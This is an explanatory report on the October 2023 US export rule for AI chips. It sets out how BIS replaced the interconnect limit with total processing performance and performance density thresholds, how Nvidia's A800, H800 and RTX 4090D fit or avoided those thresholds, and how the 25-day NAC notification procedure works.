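# The October 2023 US chip export rule: from interconnect limits to total processing performance and performance density

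## The 2022 interconnect limit and why BIS abandoned it

On 17 October 2023 the US government changed the technical test for which artificial intelligence (AI) chips need a licence for export to China. The new rule dropped a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, kept the limit on how fast it computes, and added one on computing performance per unit of chip area. As a result, two Nvidia products that had been sold legally in China, the A800 and the H800, began to require a licence.

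The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of civilian goods that also have military uses. It describes these goods in a public catalogue, the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code and a technical description. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090. If a product fits the description and the entry covers the country of destination, the exporter must get a licence from BIS before shipping. BIS can grant the licence, but under a "presumption of denial" officials start from refusal, and the applicant has to give them a strong reason to decide otherwise. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, released on 7 October 2022, first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and applied this presumption to most licence applications. The rule also covered chips that foreign factories make with US technology.

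Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary for export administration at BIS, set out the military reasons for the rule in *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) rule* (2022). She argued that AI built on advanced chips can make military planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and that armed forces can use it for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. BIS also cited weapons design, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of citizens. On this reasoning, the chips that matter most are those that can train powerful AI models, so a good test identifies those chips.

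Training consists largely of repeatedly multiplying big tables of numbers. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain that graphics processing units (GPUs) suit this work because they carry out many such calculations in parallel. But a large model does not fit in the memory of one GPU, and one GPU would take far too long to train it. Developers therefore divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging intermediate results. Inside a server, which typically holds eight GPUs, that traffic runs over NVLink, Nvidia's own fast connection, while traffic between servers runs over a much slower network. A chip's interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which it can exchange data with other chips, usually given in gigabytes per second.

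### The October 2022 test

In its first version, entry 3A090 covered a chip only if the chip met two conditions together:

- **Computing performance:** bit length of an operation × trillions of operations per second ≥ 4800
- **Interconnect:** total transfer rate to and from other chips ≥ 600 gigabytes per second

The first condition multiplies speed by bit length to put different bit lengths on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4800. If the product differed between bit lengths, the highest one counted. Exporters had to use the chip's theoretical maximum speed, with every part of it running at once.

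For the second condition, exporters added up the transfer rates in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, except its connections to volatile memory (the working memory that holds data while the chip runs). The condition also covered any chip "programmable to have" the prohibited rate, so a manufacturer could not sell a fast chip with a software setting that slowed it down and leave the customer to switch the setting off.

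Kendler described the targets as chips with very high performance that were "also capable of very rapidly sending information to other chips". The reasoning was presumably that large-scale training depends on constant exchange between chips. A chip that computes quickly but communicates slowly would then work poorly in a training cluster, because it would spend much of its time waiting for data. The interconnect condition also kept the rule narrow. A high-end gaming card can compute as fast as some datacenter chips, but it stayed outside the entry because it lacks the fast links.

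A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded the limits on both computing performance and interconnect bandwidth, so a designer could avoid the rule by lowering whichever mattered less to the customer. For the test to work, bandwidth had to be about as valuable in training as computing performance. Otherwise manufacturers would reduce bandwidth and keep computing performance the same.

### The A800 and the H800

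The rule covered Nvidia's leading products, the A100 and the newer H100. Within weeks, in November 2022, the company disclosed a replacement for the A100 called the A800, which cut the transfer rate from 600 gigabytes per second to 400. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters, as reported in Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*, that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". The second phrase matches the rule's clause on programmable chips almost word for word. Most of the other key specifications were the same as the A100's, according to a trade report by Li. ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List* put the China sales at stake at roughly $400 million in a single quarter.

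The H800 followed in March 2023. A chip industry source in China told Reuters, in a report carried by Asia Financial, that the main change was a cut in the transfer rate to about half that of the H100. Nvidia confirmed in the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using the chip. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek later reported in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that its H800s had an NVLink bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900. Nvidia had also reduced the chip's 64-bit performance, which matters for scientific simulation, but AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer.

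| Chip | Computing performance (bits × trillions of operations per second) | Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | Covered by 3A090 in October 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 4,990 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | same as A100 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | same as H100 | 400 | No |

As the table shows, the A100 was so close to both limits that cutting its computing performance by about 4 per cent, instead of its bandwidth, would also have exempted it from the rule. For the H100, Nvidia would have had to cut computing performance by some 70 per cent to get below 4800, but could get below 600 by cutting bandwidth by a little over a third. The H800 therefore reached China with more than three times the computing performance that BIS had chosen as its limit.

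### Why slower links did not stop training

At the time, it was reasonable to expect the A800's slower interconnect to reduce performance. Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Reuters that the chip was a significant downgrade for datacenters that rely on thousands of chips, according to ETCentric. The size of the loss depends on how much computing the chip does while data moves between chips.

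Suppose, with invented numbers, that one step of training takes 10 seconds of calculation and 4 seconds of communication over NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second. At 400 gigabytes per second, the same communication takes 9 seconds. If the chip calculates first and communicates afterwards, the step grows from 14 seconds to 19, an increase of more than a third. If it does both at once, the step takes only as long as the slower of the two, which is 10 seconds at either link speed. With this overlap, the slower link lengthens the step only if communication takes longer than calculation. For example, if communication had originally taken 6 seconds, it would take 13.5 over the slower link, and so would the whole step, even with perfect overlap.

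So a developer with slow links has to run communication at the same time as calculation and divide the model in a way that keeps traffic low. DeepSeek did both when it trained V3, a large language model, and described the work in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The company used 2,048 H800s, eight to a server. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) took 2.788 million chip-hours, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). That is about 57 days on 2,048 chips.

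DeepSeek's most important decision was to train without tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits a single multiplication among several chips. Chips that split a multiplication this way must combine their partial results in layer after layer of the model, and NVLink's speed matters most for this kind of traffic. DeepSeek's engineers made tensor parallelism unnecessary by reducing the memory that training needed.

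DeepSeek also divided the model in two other ways. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group. DeepSeek used 16 of these stages. In expert parallelism, different chips hold different "experts", which are sub-networks of the model. Only a few experts process any given token. DeepSeek spread them over 64 chips in eight servers. Expert parallelism also produces heavy traffic, because every chip may have to send tokens to every other, and much of that traffic has to travel between servers.

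To hide that traffic, the engineers wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates how to correct the model. DualPipe pairs part of a forward pass with part of a backward pass, so that a chip can calculate for one while it exchanges data for the other. DeepSeek also wrote its own communication routines and set aside part of each GPU to run them. The company reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that these measures allowed both the expert traffic and the pipeline traffic to be "fully hidden" behind calculation.

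DeepSeek also fitted each server with eight network cards, one for every GPU, to make up for the slower NVLink. Each card can carry 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, and DeepSeek got more than 40 gigabytes per second in practice. Even the H800's reduced NVLink, at 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, is about four times as fast as one of these cards. The network was therefore the bottleneck for traffic between servers, and it would have been the same bottleneck for H100s using the same cards. The 2022 limit had little effect on communication among the 256 servers, although it slowed communication among the eight GPUs within each one.

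These workarounds had drawbacks. DeepSeek called the loss of NVLink bandwidth significant, and the part of each GPU that handles communication cannot do calculations at the same time. DualPipe also keeps two copies of the model's parameters in memory, as *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* points out, although later work found a way to avoid the duplication. DeepSeek did not publish the same training run on H100s, so its reports do not show exactly how much performance it lost. A less skilled team, or one with a model that needed tensor parallelism, might have lost more. Still, getting around the limit took engineering work that only had to be done once, and DeepSeek has since published the communication code for others to use. A limit on computing performance is harder to get around, because better scheduling cannot make a chip calculate faster than its maximum.

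### What BIS conceded

DeepSeek's results came more than a year after BIS had changed the test, so they cannot have been its evidence. BIS explained its reasons briefly in the preamble to the October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It wrote that it had continued to study how well the 2022 controls worked, drawing on open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community, and had learned that certain additional chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it already controlled. It also described chips below the 2022 limits as "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

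In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS announced that it was removing interconnect bandwidth as a parameter, citing public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. It did not specify which comments or developments. The comments on 3A090 that BIS summarised in the rule do not make the reason clear. Most asked for a clearer way to calculate performance, and the one about the transfer rate asked for a better definition of it.

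In these passages BIS did not call the interconnect limit a failure or name Nvidia, but outside analysts made the connection. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observed that BIS had removed the parameter Nvidia had designed its China chips around, and stressed that Nvidia had acted legally. The research firm Rhodium Group wrote in *All In* that BIS had "recognized the imperfection of its original performance thresholds". That is a fair reading, because BIS found uncontrolled chips nearly as good as controlled ones and then deleted the only limit that separated them.

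In the preamble to the 2023 rule, BIS answers the commenter who wanted a better definition of the transfer rate (Topic 21) by writing that "BIS retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090". (An ECCN is an entry's code on the control list.) But the final text of 3A090 contains no transfer rate. It sets limits on total processing performance, the new name for the performance measure, and on performance density, which is total processing performance divided by chip area. A transfer-rate limit of 150 gigabytes per second does appear in a lower-tier entry, 3A991.p, but BIS controls that entry only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not by themselves create a licence requirement for China. The reply looks like a leftover from an earlier draft. Exporters have to follow the text of 3A090, which agrees with the press release.

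An administration official told reporters that the new rule "sets a bright line restriction" on chips that exceed either of two parameters, according to Export Compliance Daily. A manufacturer could therefore no longer avoid the restriction by lowering only one value. With the interconnect condition gone, computing performance was enough to bring both the H800 and the A800 under control. BIS added performance density because a limit on performance alone would have let buyers assemble the same total from a larger number of weaker chips.

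## How total processing performance and performance density decide which chips are restricted

To classify a chip under the October 2023 version of 3A090, an exporter calculates the chip's total processing performance (TPP), divides that by the chip's area to get its performance density, and determines whether the chip is a datacenter product. The definitions are harder than the arithmetic, because reading one term differently can double or halve the result.

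### Total processing performance

BIS defines TPP with a formula in the technical notes to the entry:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third (D = A × B + C). Multiplying tables of numbers consists almost entirely of this step, so it is a natural unit for AI work. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. A datasheet figure already includes the 2, so an exporter who starts from one only needs to multiply it by the bit length.

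Nvidia's specifications for the A100, for example, list 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. That is 156 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so the TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. As in the 2022 rule, the exporter uses the highest result across all bit lengths. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their TPPs. BIS assumes the peak rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims in its product literature, so a company cannot declare a lower speed than it advertises.

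The measure is extremely similar to the one in the October 2022 rule, as CSET noted, and the limit of 4800 did not change. What BIS added was precision. One commenter had pointed out that "operation" had no definition in the old rule and no consistent meaning in the industry. BIS agreed that this was ambiguous. It considered publishing a practitioner's guide to the calculation, then decided with its technical advisory committee to rewrite the entry instead. The new notes settle three questions:

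- **What is one operation?** A multiply-accumulate could count as one operation or two. BIS counts two.
- **Which bit length applies?** A chip may multiply 8-bit numbers but keep the running total in 16 bits. BIS uses the longest input to the multiplication, which here is 8 bits.
- **Do skipped calculations count?** Nvidia's datacenter chips since 2020 can save work on tables in which at least two of every four values are zero, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. Datasheets often quote the faster speed that results. BIS uses the speed for "dense" tables, in which the chip skips nothing.

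Within days of the rule's release, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) warned in *Wafer Wars* that some readings of the bit-length rule might restrict even the RTX 4080, a gaming card. The card performs 320 trillion operations per second on 8-bit inputs with a 16-bit running total. Multiplying 320 by 16 gives 5,120, which is above the limit, but under the technical notes the multiplier is 8, which gives 2,560.

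### Performance density

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area**

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and one package can contain several. The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors. Logic dies do the computing, while other dies only store data. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current rises above the silicon surface instead of lying flat in it. Manufacturers typically use this design at 16 nanometres and below, according to CSET. Dies made with older processes don't count towards the applicable area, so a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's density by packaging an advanced die with a large, cheap, older one.

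The technical notes did not mention caches, which are small, fast memories built into a logic die, or the stacks of high-bandwidth memory that sit beside the logic die in many datacenter chips. In a briefing on 6 November 2023, which CSET reported, Thea Kendler of BIS explained that the whole logic die, including its caches, counts toward the area used to calculate performance density, but separate memory stacks do not. Including the stacks would have lowered the density of every chip that uses them, making those chips less likely to be restricted.

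### The thresholds

BIS divided restricted chips into two tiers. Exporters need a licence to ship datacenter chips in 3A090.a to China, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. Chips in 3A090.b are in what Rhodium Group called a gray zone. Exporters can ship them to China if they notify BIS first and it does not object. The table gives the range of performance density for each tier at each level of TPP.

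| TPP | Outside 3A090 | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | Any density | None | None |
| 1600 to below 2400 | Below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2400 to below 4800 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4800 or more | None | None | Any density |

The two tiers overlap because one clause of 3A090.b covers chips with a TPP of "1600 or more" and a density from 3.2 to below 5.92, with no upper limit on TPP. For example, a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a density of 4 fits both tiers. The stricter tier applies to datacenter chips, because BIS does not allow the notification route for any datacenter chip that meets the limits in 3A090.a.

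Both limits in the top tier seem to be based on the A100. Rhodium Group pointed out that the performance density limit of 5.92 is just below that chip's density of 6.04, and the TPP limit of 4,800 is just below its TPP of 4,992.

### The datacenter criterion

The thresholds apply in full only to chips "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Any other chip is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4800, whatever its performance density. At 4800 or above, it falls into 3A090.a, but the exporter can use the notification route. CSET gave the RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, as an example of a chip in this second group.

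BIS needed an exemption like this once it dropped the interconnect bandwidth threshold, which had kept gaming cards out of the 2022 rule. Before the change, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had said that a test based only on computing power would be simpler than one that also counted bandwidth. But such a test would have to cover less powerful chips, according to CNAS's *America's commercial sanctions on China could get much worse*, and could catch the processors used in video games, a market worth $40 billion a year. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep the new limits from covering a growing number of non-datacenter chips in future. The exemption only partly does this, because its ceiling is fixed at 4800 and gaming cards get faster with each generation.

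CSET expected BIS and companies' lawyers to judge whether a chip is for datacenters by its features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and by how the manufacturer describes it in press releases and datasheets. Either is enough, because the criterion is "designed or marketed". A company could therefore bring a chip under the stricter limits just by advertising it to datacenter customers.

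The distinction between datacenter and non-datacenter chips is the least technical part of the test. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) calls it "marketing-based" and argues that regulators could base it on architecture instead, by specifying gaming chips whose design inherently limits their AI performance. In the same document that introduced the criterion, BIS asked the public how to define non-datacenter chips more specifically.

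### The A100, the H100 and the L4

The next table applies the formulas to four Nvidia designs. The L4 is a small datacenter card, and the V100 was Nvidia's leading datacenter chip in 2017. The A100's die area and density are from Rhodium Group, and the other figures follow from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Result for a datacenter chip |
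|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| H100 and H800 | about 15,800 | 814 | about 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | about 1,940 | 294 | about 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | about 2.5 | Outside 3A090 |

Removing the interconnect condition was enough to restrict the A800 and H800, because they have the same TPP as the A100 and H100. Patel and colleagues also attribute the ban on the two chips to this change, and say it blocked Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X and MI300 as well. The A800 and H800 also exceed the density limit, so they would have failed the new test even if BIS had set the TPP limit higher.

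The L4 falls under 3A090.a because of its performance density. Its TPP is only about 40 per cent of the 4800 limit, so a limit on performance alone would not have covered it, but its die is about a third the size of the A100's. Patel and colleagues were surprised, and described the L4 as well below the level that even "China hawks" wanted to restrict. A gaming chip with the same TPP and die area would be outside 3A090.

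### Why BIS measured density

BIS added the density limit to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Dividing a design into smaller pieces does not change its density, because each piece's performance and area fall in the same proportion.

Suppose a manufacturer splits an A100-class chip into two equal parts, each with a TPP of 2,496 and an area of 413 square millimetres. If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, the manufacturer could sell the halves freely, and a buyer could install two for every A100. But each half still has a density of 6.04, so it falls into 3A090.a. Splitting the chip into three gives each part a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so these parts are also restricted. Splitting it into four reduces the TPP of each part to 1,248, below the 1,600 floor, so density no longer matters and the manufacturer can sell all four without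 a licence under 3A090.

The rule makes the pieces of a split chip smaller, especially for newer designs, but does not prevent splitting. Without the density limit, a manufacturer could have divided an H100-class chip into four parts, each with a total processing performance of about 3,950, and sold them all. The limit means the manufacturer needs ten parts of about 80 square millimetres each. Ten small chips need ten packages and far more connections than one large chip, and results that used to stay within a single die have to travel between chips.

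A flat TPP limit of 1600 would also have restricted the chips split into halves and thirds, without measuring area. CSET's analysts thought officials probably wanted to lower the limit to 1600, but that this alone would have captured discontinued datacenter chips and consumer gaming chips that the government did not want to control. They interpreted density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Better designs and manufacturing processes fit more operations per second into the same area, which usually also saves energy and makes training cheaper.

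The V100 has a slightly higher TPP than the L4, so a limit of 1600 on TPP alone would restrict both. But the V100 has nearly three times the area, so its performance density is too low for 3A090 to cover it. BIS's explanation and CSET's are compatible, because the 1600 floor limits how far a manufacturer can usefully split a chip, and the density condition keeps that floor from restricting old chips.

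### Several chips on one board

Selling the four small chips together on one circuit board does not avoid the restrictions. Exporters have to calculate TPP and density at the highest level of integration, up to and including the circuit board, as CSET explains. The regulations define "integrated circuit" broadly enough to include several packages bonded to a common board. Four quarter-size A100s on one board therefore have a combined TPP of 4,992 and fall into 3A090.a. The same applies to chiplets, which are small dies combined in a single package. BIS had treated both cases this way since October 2022.

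A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers that contain at least one chip meeting the limits in 3A090.a. A commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with only one such chip, but BIS refused because exporters could use the exemption to get around the chip limits.

The calculation does not extend beyond a single board, though. If a buyer imports thousands of boards, each below the limits, and connects them in a datacenter, 3A090 does not add up their performance. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* does not cap the number of such boards exporters may sell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the controls rest on assumptions they do not themselves secure, including that restricted buyers can be stopped from aggregating weaker chips.

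BIS was evidently considering a more direct solution, as it asked for proposals for chips that physically could not work in very large groups, which it could exempt from 3A090. In its example, a set of up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly with each other, but communication with anything outside the set would be limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. The chips would use cryptographic signatures to identify the other members of the set. Such a set could train small or medium-sized models, but would be of little use in a much larger cluster. Interconnect bandwidth would then have returned to the rule as a condition for exemption.

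### The gaps and the cost of a larger die

Three kinds of datacenter chip remain outside 3A090:

- chips with a TPP below 1600, at any density
- chips with a TPP from 1600 to below 2400 and a density below 3.2
- chips with a TPP from 2400 to below 4800 and a density below 1.6

Performance density is performance divided by die area, so a manufacturer can lower it by making the die larger. Empty space on a logic die appears to count toward that area, because the rule includes "all die area" of non-planar logic dies. Kendler's clarification on caches supports the same reading. Patel and colleagues wrote that Nvidia "can't stuff a bunch of blank silicon" into a chip to get around the limit, but the rule's text does not support that claim.

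Cost is the main obstacle to avoiding the restrictions by enlarging a chip. An L4 would need to grow from 294 square millimetres to about 328 to leave 3A090.a, but this modest increase would only move it into 3A090.b. To leave the entry altogether, it would have to reach about 605 square millimetres, more than twice its original size, and each silicon wafer would yield fewer than half as many chips.

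Larger dies are also more likely to contain a manufacturing defect. Rhodium Group illustrated this with a wafer that has 20 random defects. If the wafer holds 600 small phone processors, 580 (97 per cent) work. If it holds 66 dies the size of an A100, only 46 (70 per cent) work. The loss would be smaller for dies padded with blank silicon, since a defect in an empty area does no harm. A manufacturer could also fill the extra space with cache, which can make a chip faster in practice without raising its TPP.

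Padding a chip with extra area to lower its performance density is unrealistic at higher performance. A chip with a TPP of 2400 would need more than 1,500 square millimetres to get below a density of 1.6, and one just under 4800 would need about 3,000. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's largest dies were already approaching the maximum area that chipmaking equipment can print at once. A manufacturer would therefore have to combine several dies and leave most of the silicon idle.

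Starting with a large die and reducing its performance is much easier. Any die of at least 750 square millimetres has a density below 3.2 once its TPP is below 2400. An H100-size die would qualify if the manufacturer disabled about 85 per cent of its computing performance. Patel and colleagues concluded that Nvidia would have to go back to something like the V100. They were nearly right on computing performance, as 2400 is only 20 per cent above the V100's TPP.

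Two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently. Neither TPP nor performance density limits a chip's memory speed, and the October 2023 rule removed 3A090's limit on connections between chips. Ning and Wentzlaff searched for chip designs that comply with the US limits and run language models well. Their best designs were 4 per cent better than a restricted baseline chip at processing a prompt and 27 per cent better at generating the response, which depends heavily on memory speed. Nvidia designed the H20, L20 and L2 to fit the gaps in the table.

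## The gray zone and the 25-day notification

Exporters can sell China some of the chips in 3A090 without a full licence if they tell BIS about the sale in advance and BIS does not object within 25 days. The provision that allows this is License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing). A license exception is a standing permission to ship a controlled product without applying for a licence, as long as the exporter meets its conditions. Two kinds of chip qualify for NAC:

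- datacenter chips in 3A090.b
- chips for other uses, such as gaming, with a TPP of 4800 or more

Officials called these "gray-zone" chips and described them as just below the new limits, which is true only of the datacenter chips. The gaming chips are above the TPP limit and would need a full licence if their makers sold them for datacenters. Computers that contain qualifying chips are also eligible.

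BIS considers these chips less powerful than the top datacenter models, but says a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still train large AI systems with them. The risk depends largely on who is buying the chips and how many they want, which TPP and performance density don't measure. A notice gives BIS and the other export control agencies that information before the chips are exported.

BIS expected about 3,000 notices a year, compared with 200 extra licence applications from the rule's other changes. This was a rough guess, because BIS's forecast of 1,700 applications a year for the October 2022 rule had been too high.

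### From purchase order to answer

The steps below follow the April 2024 wording of the regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*.

1. The exporter gets a written purchase order from the customer.
2. At least 25 calendar days before the first shipment, the exporter files a notice through BIS's online application system. It gives the chip's TPP and performance density, and includes a datasheet or similar document showing how the manufacturer designed and marketed the chip.
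3. BIS reviews the notice together with the other export control agencies.
4. On the 25th day, BIS's tracking system either issues a confirmation number, which the exporter enters in the customs filing for the shipment, or tells the exporter to apply for a licence.

BIS can refuse before the 25th day, but the regulation provides for approval only on that day. An exporter who hears nothing still has to wait for the confirmation number. The 25-day clock stops if government funding lapses, if a disaster such as extreme weather disrupts government services, or if BIS's computer system is down for several days.

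One notice can cover many shipments of the same product to the same end user, up to the quantity and dollar value listed on it. Those figures can be estimates of future sales, but the exporter still needs a purchase order for every shipment. Commercial samples are exempt from the purchase order requirement, but samples going to China still need a notice. Transfers from one party to another within China do not.

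If BIS objects, the exporter can apply for a licence. Under the October 2023 rule, BIS reviewed applications to export any 3A090 chip to China, including gray-zone chips, under a presumption of denial. In April 2024 BIS added a case-by-case policy for gray-zone chips to its end-use controls, which restrict exports according to how the buyer will use them. It described the chips as "less sensitive". Where that policy applies, an objection delays the sale but may not prevent it.

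Some buyers cannot receive chips under NAC. The original rule barred NAC shipments for a "military end use" or to a "military end user". US regulations define military end users to include armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies, as well as companies whose work supports military end uses. NAC also does not override the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. Exporters therefore cannot use NAC to supply the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads, which BIS added to the list on the day it released the rule.

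In April 2024 BIS deleted the military clause as redundant, because NAC already excluded any sale that needed a licence under the general end-use and end-user rules. But BIS had written in October 2023 that the clause covered more countries than the general military rules, so deleting it seems to have narrowed the ban in some countries.

### Who has to notify BIS

The October 2022 rule applied to China and Macau. The October 2023 rule added 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, according to CSET. Some of these are under a US arms embargo, as China is, and BIS treats them the same way it treats China. It is more lenient with the others, which it lists because of concerns about national security or missile technology.

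BIS also began to consider where a buyer's parent company is based. It cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in datacenters outside China. The table gives the requirements after the April 2024 corrections. Most of the examples are adapted from CSET.

| Buyer | Example | Top-tier datacenter chip (H100) | Gray-zone chip (RTX 4090) |
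|---|---|---|---|
| Company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Alibaba in China | Full licence, usually denied | Notice to BIS |
| Foreign subsidiary of a company based in one of those countries | Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam | Full licence, usually denied | Notice to BIS |
| Other company in a country listed for national security or missile concerns | Subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud in Saudi Arabia | Full licence, usually approved | No notice |
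| Other company in the rest of the world | German company in Germany | No licence under 3A090 | No notice |

The second row changed in April 2024, when BIS extended the notification requirement to Chinese-owned companies "wherever located". CSET had read the original rule as allowing exporters to send an RTX 4090 to a Baidu subsidiary in Vietnam or a ByteDance subsidiary in the United Kingdom without notifying BIS. BIS presented the change as a clarification, but the October 2023 rule had required notice only for shipments to Macau and countries under an arms embargo, so CSET's reading was correct.

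In June 2026, Beijing criticised new US guidance on the treatment of foreign subsidiaries. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reported that lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction.

### The RTX 4090 and the RTX 4090D

Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion AI operations per second. BIS uses the chip's speed on dense matrices, which is half that, or about 661 trillion operations per second at 8 bits.

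**TPP of the RTX 4090 = 660.6 × 8 ≈ 5,285**

At 16 bits the card performs 330.3 trillion operations per second, which gives the same TPP. This is slightly higher than the A100's TPP and about 10 per cent above the 4800 limit, so exporters have to notify BIS before they ship the card to China.

In its press release, BIS said it wanted more visibility into shipments of "a small number of high-end gaming chips" to prevent their misuse. The exemption for transfers inside China limits that visibility. A Chinese distributor could receive cards under a notice and resell them to another company in China without either having to notify BIS again. The resale would still need a licence if the new buyer were on the Entity List, but BIS would have to find out about it some other way.

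In late December 2023, Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for the Chinese market. It has 14,592 CUDA cores (small processing units), down from 16,384 in the RTX 4090, but the same top clock speed of 2.52 gigahertz. Nvidia advertises it at 1,177 trillion AI operations per second, or about 588.5 trillion on dense matrices.

**TPP of the RTX 4090D = 588.5 × 8 ≈ 4,708**

This is about 2 per cent below the limit, and the card is not a datacenter product, so it is outside 3A090 and needs neither a notice nor a licence. Its performance density makes no difference, although at roughly 7.7 it is well above the 5.92 that would put a datacenter chip in the top tier. If Nvidia sold the same silicon for datacenters, it would need a full licence to ship it to China, and BIS would presumably refuse.

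Nvidia gave up about 11 per cent of the card's computing performance to avoid the notification requirement. One likely reason is that each notice covers one end user, which suits a large order from a single company better than a gaming card that may have many thousands of users. Nvidia may also have wanted to avoid the risk of a refusal.

### Speed and uncertainty

In Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, an administration official called NAC "streamlined and efficient" and said it would take less time than a licence application. The same official warned that exporters who failed to notify BIS could face penalties.

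CSET called the procedure an "expedited license", which describes how it works for China better than "notification" does, because the exporter has to apply and can't ship the chips until the agencies agree. CSET also described the standard of review as "unknown", and the April 2024 text did not clarify it. The regulation lists what the exporter has to submit, but gives no criteria for deciding whether to object. With an ordinary licence application, the exporter at least knows whether BIS is inclined to approve or deny it. The regulation also doesn't require BIS to publish its decisions, which would help later applicants work out the standard.

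An exporter can reduce the uncertainty by asking BIS for an official classification of the chip. BIS made this optional but recommended it, because officials would then already know the chip's performance. The classification settles whether the chip is eligible for NAC, but BIS could still object to a particular sale.

A quick answer also comes too late to help a chip designer much. The exporter needs a purchase order before it can ship, so a company has to develop the chip and find a customer before it learns whether BIS will allow the sale. If BIS objects, the 25-day limit has shortened the wait, but the company has already paid to develop the chip.

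Even a company whose first sales went through could not count on later ones. Rhodium Group pointed out that anyone selling high-end chips to China would have to consider the risk that BIS would change the thresholds after seeing how the industry worked around them. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), likewise warned that gray-zone chips could later face licensing restrictions. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters that the administration would update the rules "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily. The notices would help BIS decide where to move the limits, since they show which chips are selling, to whom and in what quantities.

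Some of this uncertainty was probably intentional. Rhodium Group read the rules as a signal to chip companies not to bother developing high-performance products for China, and a vague standard discourages them more than a clear one. But it also gives companies a reason to avoid the gray zone, and if they do, BIS receives fewer notices and learns less. Nvidia's choices are consistent with this, since neither the RTX 4090D nor its datacenter chips for China after the rule (the H20, L20 and L2) needed notice.

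### Changes since April 2024

The April 2024 corrections also split the exception in two. NAC now covers only exports that require a notice. A new exception in the same section, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), covers exports that do not require one, such as the sale of an RTX 4090 to OVHcloud's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia. It also covers transfers within China. Exporters using ACA still need a written purchase order and must follow the restrictions on buyers and end uses.

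By late December 2024, BIS had excluded 3A090.c, a newer paragraph covering high-bandwidth memory, from both exceptions. The exclusion did not affect the processors in 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

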